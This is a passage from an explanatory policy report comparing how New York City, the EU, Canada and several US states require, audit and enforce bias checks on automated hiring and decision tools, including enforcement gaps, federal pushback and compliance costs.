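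The 17 are potential breaches and may include more than one by the same company, so they don't show that half the companies broke the law. All 32 companies came from lists, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, of employers that had published audits, so neither review could show how many other employers should have published one.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but when the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, especially since few applicants would know enough to complain.

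The department had better ways to investigate. The comptroller found that the department could look for breaches without waiting for a complaint, although Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving it no such power. The department also had a formal workbook for assessing cases and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither when it reviewed the 32 companies.

Testimony by the department's commissioner six months earlier helps to explain this. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed. She described its approach as "education-first".

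In its reply to the comptroller, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits every year, and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

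However, the department declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches. It said it might look at some of the potential breaches the auditors had found, but it would not commit to a full investigation. If it keeps to that position, it will check published audits more carefully but still have little chance of finding the missing ones.

### Signs of change by late 2026

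The department has since gained a more forceful leader, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and became commissioner in early 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new division for research and data analysis. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a speech in which Levine emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws.

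These changes answer part of the department's complaint about resources, but they don't guarantee more attention to hiring tools. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory the tools they use, yet much of the activity it describes concerns prices and subscriptions. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still warned employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but leaves the duties of private employers unchanged.

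Local Law 144 depends partly on the threat of federal enforcement of disparate impact law, which the federal government has weakened. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the EEOC, criticises the Trump administration for attacking disparate impact law and calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding employers to account when automated systems violate workers' rights. If federal regulators are unlikely to act on a low impact ratio, employers have less reason to hide one, but also less reason to fix the tool. Private plaintiffs and the city's Commission on Human Rights could still act.

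### What the law has achieved

The law has produced new public evidence. Gerchick and colleagues collected reports from 11 auditors, covering tools from 22 vendors, and turned the results into a public dataset that other researchers can use to check their work and compare later audits. Much of what is known about the law's flaws comes from the documents it required companies to publish.

The law has done less for applicants. Wright and colleagues found no report that explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a well-explained impact ratio of 0.85 would be little help to a woman who needs the job and can't ask for another kind of assessment. She also wouldn't know whether the company's recruiters were fairer than its software, because the law doesn't require employers to measure recruiters' bias.

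The law may have had more influence on employers, by making them ask what their tools do and whether they need them. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. How many employers did the same is unknown, and so is the effect on applicants. An employer that goes back to human screening no longer needs an audit, so the law will not reveal whether its recruiters are more biased than the tool was.

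## How other laws require and enforce audits

New York City's law makes employers hire an outsider to test their software for bias, but few laws elsewhere do. The European Union requires outside audits of the largest online platforms, but lets most vendors of hiring and welfare tools check their own products. Canadian federal departments score their own systems. Colorado, California, Illinois and Connecticut rely mainly on notices, appeals and discrimination law. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

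| Law and status | Trigger | Standard | Who checks | Access | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: hiring and welfare tools from December 2027 | Selling or using a tool for a listed high-risk purpose | Rules on data, bias, accuracy and human oversight | Usually the vendor | Regulators can demand documents, data and sometimes code | Entry in an EU database | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
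| EU Digital Services Act: in force | At least 45 million EU users a month | The Act's duties, including assessing risks of discrimination | A firm the platform hires | Auditors and approved researchers can obtain data | Audit report, minus secrets | Up to 6% of turnover |
| Canada's directive: in force | A federal department automates all or part of a decision | Requirements that rise with a risk score | The department, plus expert reviewers for riskier systems | No general right for outsiders | The scored assessment | No fines |
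| Colorado: from January 2027 | A tool materially influences an important decision | Notice, explanation and human review | No auditor | Applicants can ask about the data used | Notice that a tool is in use | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| California: from January 2027 | A tool replaces human judgement at a larger business | Notice, opt-out or appeal, and a risk assessment | The business | The regulator can demand the assessment | Notice to consumers | Fines per violation |
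| Illinois: since January 2026 | An employer uses AI in employment decisions | No discriminatory effect, plus notice | No auditor | Through a complaint or lawsuit | Notice to employees | Discrimination law remedies |
| Connecticut: notices from October 2027 | A tool is a substantial factor in an employment decision | Notice, plus existing discrimination law | No auditor | Through a complaint or lawsuit | Notice to applicants and employees | Discrimination law remedies |

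### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and regulates others that it classes as *high-risk*. These include safety parts of products such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and biometrics. The supermarket chain's hiring tool would be on that list if the chain used it in the EU.

The vendor, which the Act calls the *provider*, would have to examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. It would also have to document the tool, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The Act sets no limit on the gap between groups, so an impact ratio of 0.69 would not automatically violate it.

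Before selling the tool, the vendor carries out a *conformity assessment*. For hiring, credit and benefits tools, the vendor checks its own documents and quality procedures against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Outside inspectors, called *notified bodies*, mainly assess biometric systems such as face recognition, and vendors of those systems can often avoid outside inspection by following official standards. Products that already needed an outside inspection still need one. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers wanted to limit outside checks at first because existing certifiers mostly know about product safety, which involves different risks.

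A vendor that follows one of those official standards, called a *harmonised standard*, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards are late: according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The quality management standard covers how a vendor organises its work and sets no limit on acceptable disparities.

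The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026. The rules for listed uses, including hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. A tool already on sale when its rules begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities will eventually have to make their older systems comply.

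In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment to the Act changed little of substance and mostly delayed its requirements. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the amendment left this burden in place. People worried about bias object instead to the delay, because European applicants must wait another year or more for the Act's protection.

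After the sale, vendors must collect and analyse data on how the tool performs throughout its life, and report serious incidents to a national authority, usually within 15 days. These incidents can include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination. The chain must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and warn the vendor about risks. Authorities can order corrections or remove a tool from the market.

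This could catch problems that an assessment before sale would miss, but only if somebody compares pass rates between groups. The vendor may never see applicants' sex, and the chain may see no reason to calculate the rates. If an investigator arrived a year later, the chain might already have lawfully deleted the logs. The Act does remove one obstacle by allowing the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

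Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A welfare office would have to do this for its fraud-detection tool, but a supermarket chain would not have to for its hiring tool.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act comes closer to the outside audit that advocates want, though it covers online platforms and search engines rather than employers. The act matters for bias because platforms decide who sees advertisements for jobs and homes, as in the case against Meta. Each year a very large platform must assess the risks its service creates, including the risk of discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. It must also pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year.

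The platform chooses the firm, but the Act restricts the choice. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from reporting false readings, so these limits are probably not enough to make auditors strict. The access rules are stronger, since the platform must answer auditors' questions and give them the data and access to its premises they need.

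Auditors rate the platform's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must later publish the report but can remove confidential material.

The first reports appeared in late 2024. Most came from large accounting firms, which typically found that a platform had met most of its duties and failed some. A negative overall opinion could mean one minor failure or several serious ones, so readers have to look at the finding for each duty. Even then they learn little about bias. An auditor can check whether a platform assessed the risk of discrimination carefully, but the Act sets no limit on how unevenly a platform may show a job advertisement to men and women.

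Researchers may be able to measure that themselves. They can ask a platform for data already public on its service, and since October 2025 approved researchers have also been able to seek internal data. To get internal data, they apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and are studying a risk the Act covers. If the regulator agrees, it requests the data from the platform, which must provide it or propose an alternative.

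In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission objected to X's blue check marks, which it said misled users, to its archive of advertisements, and to the barriers it had created for researchers seeking public data. The fine was partly a punishment for withholding the kind of evidence that an outside audit needs, though the decision did not find that X had discriminated against anyone.

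### Canada's scored assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies only to the federal government. Since 2020, it has required departments to complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using a system that automates all or part of a decision about a person or business. Systems that predate the directive's June 2025 revision had another year to meet the new requirements.

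Some questions add risk points, for example if the decision affects someone's freedom or income, or if the algorithm is hard to explain. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's level: Level I is up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that. Other questions give points for precautions such as consultation and testing for bias. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can reduce its risk score by 15%.

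The reduction can remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. Suppose a department's benefits tool has a risk score of 58%, which is Level III, where that requirement applies. With enough precautions, the score falls to about 49%, which is Level II, where the software can decide alone. The department answers the questions itself, so it has a reason to describe its precautions favorably.

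The directive does include some outside scrutiny. At least one qualified expert must review any system at Level II or above, and the department must publish a summary of the review. The expert can be a university researcher or a contractor, but can also come from the government. Departments must also test for unintended bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards.

The Treasury Board, which issued the directive, enforces it through internal management, so no court fines a department that ignores it. Only a small share of automated government tools have a published assessment, which suggests that this enforcement is weak. But the count may include tools that the directive doesn't cover, so it doesn't measure how many departments disobeyed.

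### Four American states

Colorado's 2024 law would have gone much further. It would have made vendors and deployers take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also required risk management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and reports to the attorney general, all of which the state has now removed, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. The law never took effect, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that the state senate had passed by 34 votes to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page.

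The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and requires no bias audit. Suppose the supermarket chain's tool rejects a woman in Colorado because of her long gap in employment. The law requires the chain to tell applicants beforehand that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the chain must explain in plain language what part the tool played. She can then correct wrong data and ask for a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision and doesn't simply defer to the score.

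The gap in her employment is real, so she has no error to correct, and the law doesn't let her correct scores or predictions. The chain has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a reviewer who thinks unbroken employment is a fair criterion may well reject her again. She wouldn't learn from the explanation or the review that far fewer women than men pass. The law also excludes some fraud prevention, so a welfare office's fraud tool might be exempt from all these duties.

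Colorado assigns blame more carefully. If someone proves unlawful discrimination under the state's existing law, the court divides the fault between vendor and deployer, and a contract can't shift one company's share to the other. Vendors must tell deployers about a tool's known limits and any important updates. Vendors and deployers must both keep records for at least three years, which would help to show which version of the tool was used to make a decision.

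Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation first, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. That is very little for a law covering jobs, housing, credit and public benefits statewide.

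California's new rules also begin on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a tool counts in California only if it "substantially replaces" human judgement and the business using it passes a threshold, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. In Colorado, a tool counts if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. The chain's tool counts in both states because nobody opens the applications that score below 70. If recruiters properly reviewed every application along with its score, the tool would still count in Colorado but not in California.

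Californians get stronger rights in return. A business must let people either opt out of the software or appeal its decision to a person who can overturn it. Employers are exempt from this duty if they use the tool only to assess ability to do the job and it does not unlawfully discriminate, which gives them a reason to test it. They must also write a risk assessment, but no outsider has to check it. Separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, treat evidence of bias testing as relevant when someone sues over a hiring tool.

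Illinois addresses discrimination most directly. Cunningham and Witt explain that since January 2026, an employer there commits a civil rights violation if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. Employers can't use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must notify employees when using AI. The state drafted detailed rules for these notices but had postponed them as of June 2026.

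From October 2027, Connecticut will require a fuller notice that covers the tool's name, its purpose, and the data it analyses. Legislators dropped an earlier proposal to make employers give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision. Using the software is not a defence against a discrimination claim, but courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias.

### Federal pressure on the states

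The Trump administration opposes disparate-impact liability and many state AI laws. In an April 2025 order, it argued that this liability pushes employers to consider race instead of judging people on merit. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In another order that month, the administration created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name. Supporters of that order say that different rules in every state hold back American companies, especially small ones.

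In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI law, partly on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department joined the suit. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the department's two arguments. The first was that the law forced developers to discriminate, because they would have to consider race and sex to prevent unintended disparities. The second was that the law unfairly exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

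The argument about disparities has wider consequences than the argument about diversity, because it could also apply to Illinois's law. The diversity argument concerned only one exemption, which lawmakers could have deleted. Like the earlier objection to disparate impact, the disparities argument is weaker when a vendor drops an irrelevant criterion for everybody. Defenders of disparate impact would add that a rule against only intentional discrimination would leave in place the 20 points that the hiring tool gives for unbroken employment, since nobody meant them to exclude women.

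Colorado changed its law before any court settled the question. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the attorney general agreed not to enforce the old version while its replacement was pending. The lawsuit was not the only cause of the change, because businesses had campaigned against the law for years. Federal objections continued after the repeal. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July still cited the repealed law.

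A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so the surviving state duties remain binding unless Congress or a court overrides them. Supporters of state laws argue that Congress has passed no equivalent protection and that federal agencies are now unlikely to pursue unintentional bias. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, a rejected applicant would have to rely mostly on older discrimination laws and on lawyers willing to take the case.

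### What compliance costs

The most common objection to all these laws is cost. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry had warned that the 2024 law would make companies avoid Colorado. The argument continues under the new law. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that the state published no estimate of what its draft rules would cost. The Chamber wants the duties to start at least 12 months after the rules are final. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

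The Chamber is right to ask for an estimate, and Europe has one, at least for vendors. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the European Commission puts the extra cost at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. The size of that burden depends on how widely the system is used. Pymetrics screened about 4.2 million applications for 156 employers, so the higher figure would come to about €260 per employer, or one cent per application. A new vendor with five customers would have to recover about €8,000 from each.

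The result also depends on what counts as one system. If a regulator treated 1,000 of pymetrics's job-specific models as separate systems, the same calculation would give about €40 million, or nearly €10 per application. A regulator can reduce the cost greatly by letting a vendor assess its shared method once, but the vendor would still need to check pass rates for each job, because Bommasani and colleagues found the disparities at that level.

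These figures leave out the benefits, such as jobs for qualified people whom a biased tool would have rejected. In Gujarat, the researchers estimated that the benefits of stricter pollution audits were more than five times their cost. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for hiring tools, and New York's experience shows that employers can pay for audits that protect hardly anyone. The cost objection is therefore stronger against weak audits than against strict ones, even though strict audits cost more.

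### Relying on discrimination law alone

Some opponents of compulsory audits argue that a duty not to discriminate is enough. An employer that could lose a lawsuit has a reason to test its tools, and it can choose a method that suits the job instead of calculating whatever ratio a city prescribes. It also gains nothing by claiming that its tool falls outside a narrow definition, since discrimination law applies to every way of choosing people. Illinois comes closest to this approach, and Connecticut adds a reward for testing.

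How well it works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the chain would lose $2 million in a discrimination case, and testing and correcting its tool would cost $50,000. If there is a 1% chance that applicants will discover the disparity and win, ignoring it has an expected cost of $20,000, so a chain that cares only about money won't test. At 5%, the expected cost is $100,000, and testing is cheaper.

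The chance is probably low without published figures, as the plaintiffs' long search for data in *Mobley v. Workday* suggests. A reward for testing may help a little, because a company that relies on its tests in court will generally have to let the other side examine them. But a company with bad results can leave them out of its defence.

Compulsory audits have a similar weakness if employers can decide not to publish, as some apparently did in New York. Even so, a duty to keep and report the figures creates evidence that people can use under discrimination law, which provides the penalty that New York's audits lack. Illinois's ban has been in force for less than a year, so there is no good evidence yet on whether employers there test their tools more often than employers elsewhere.
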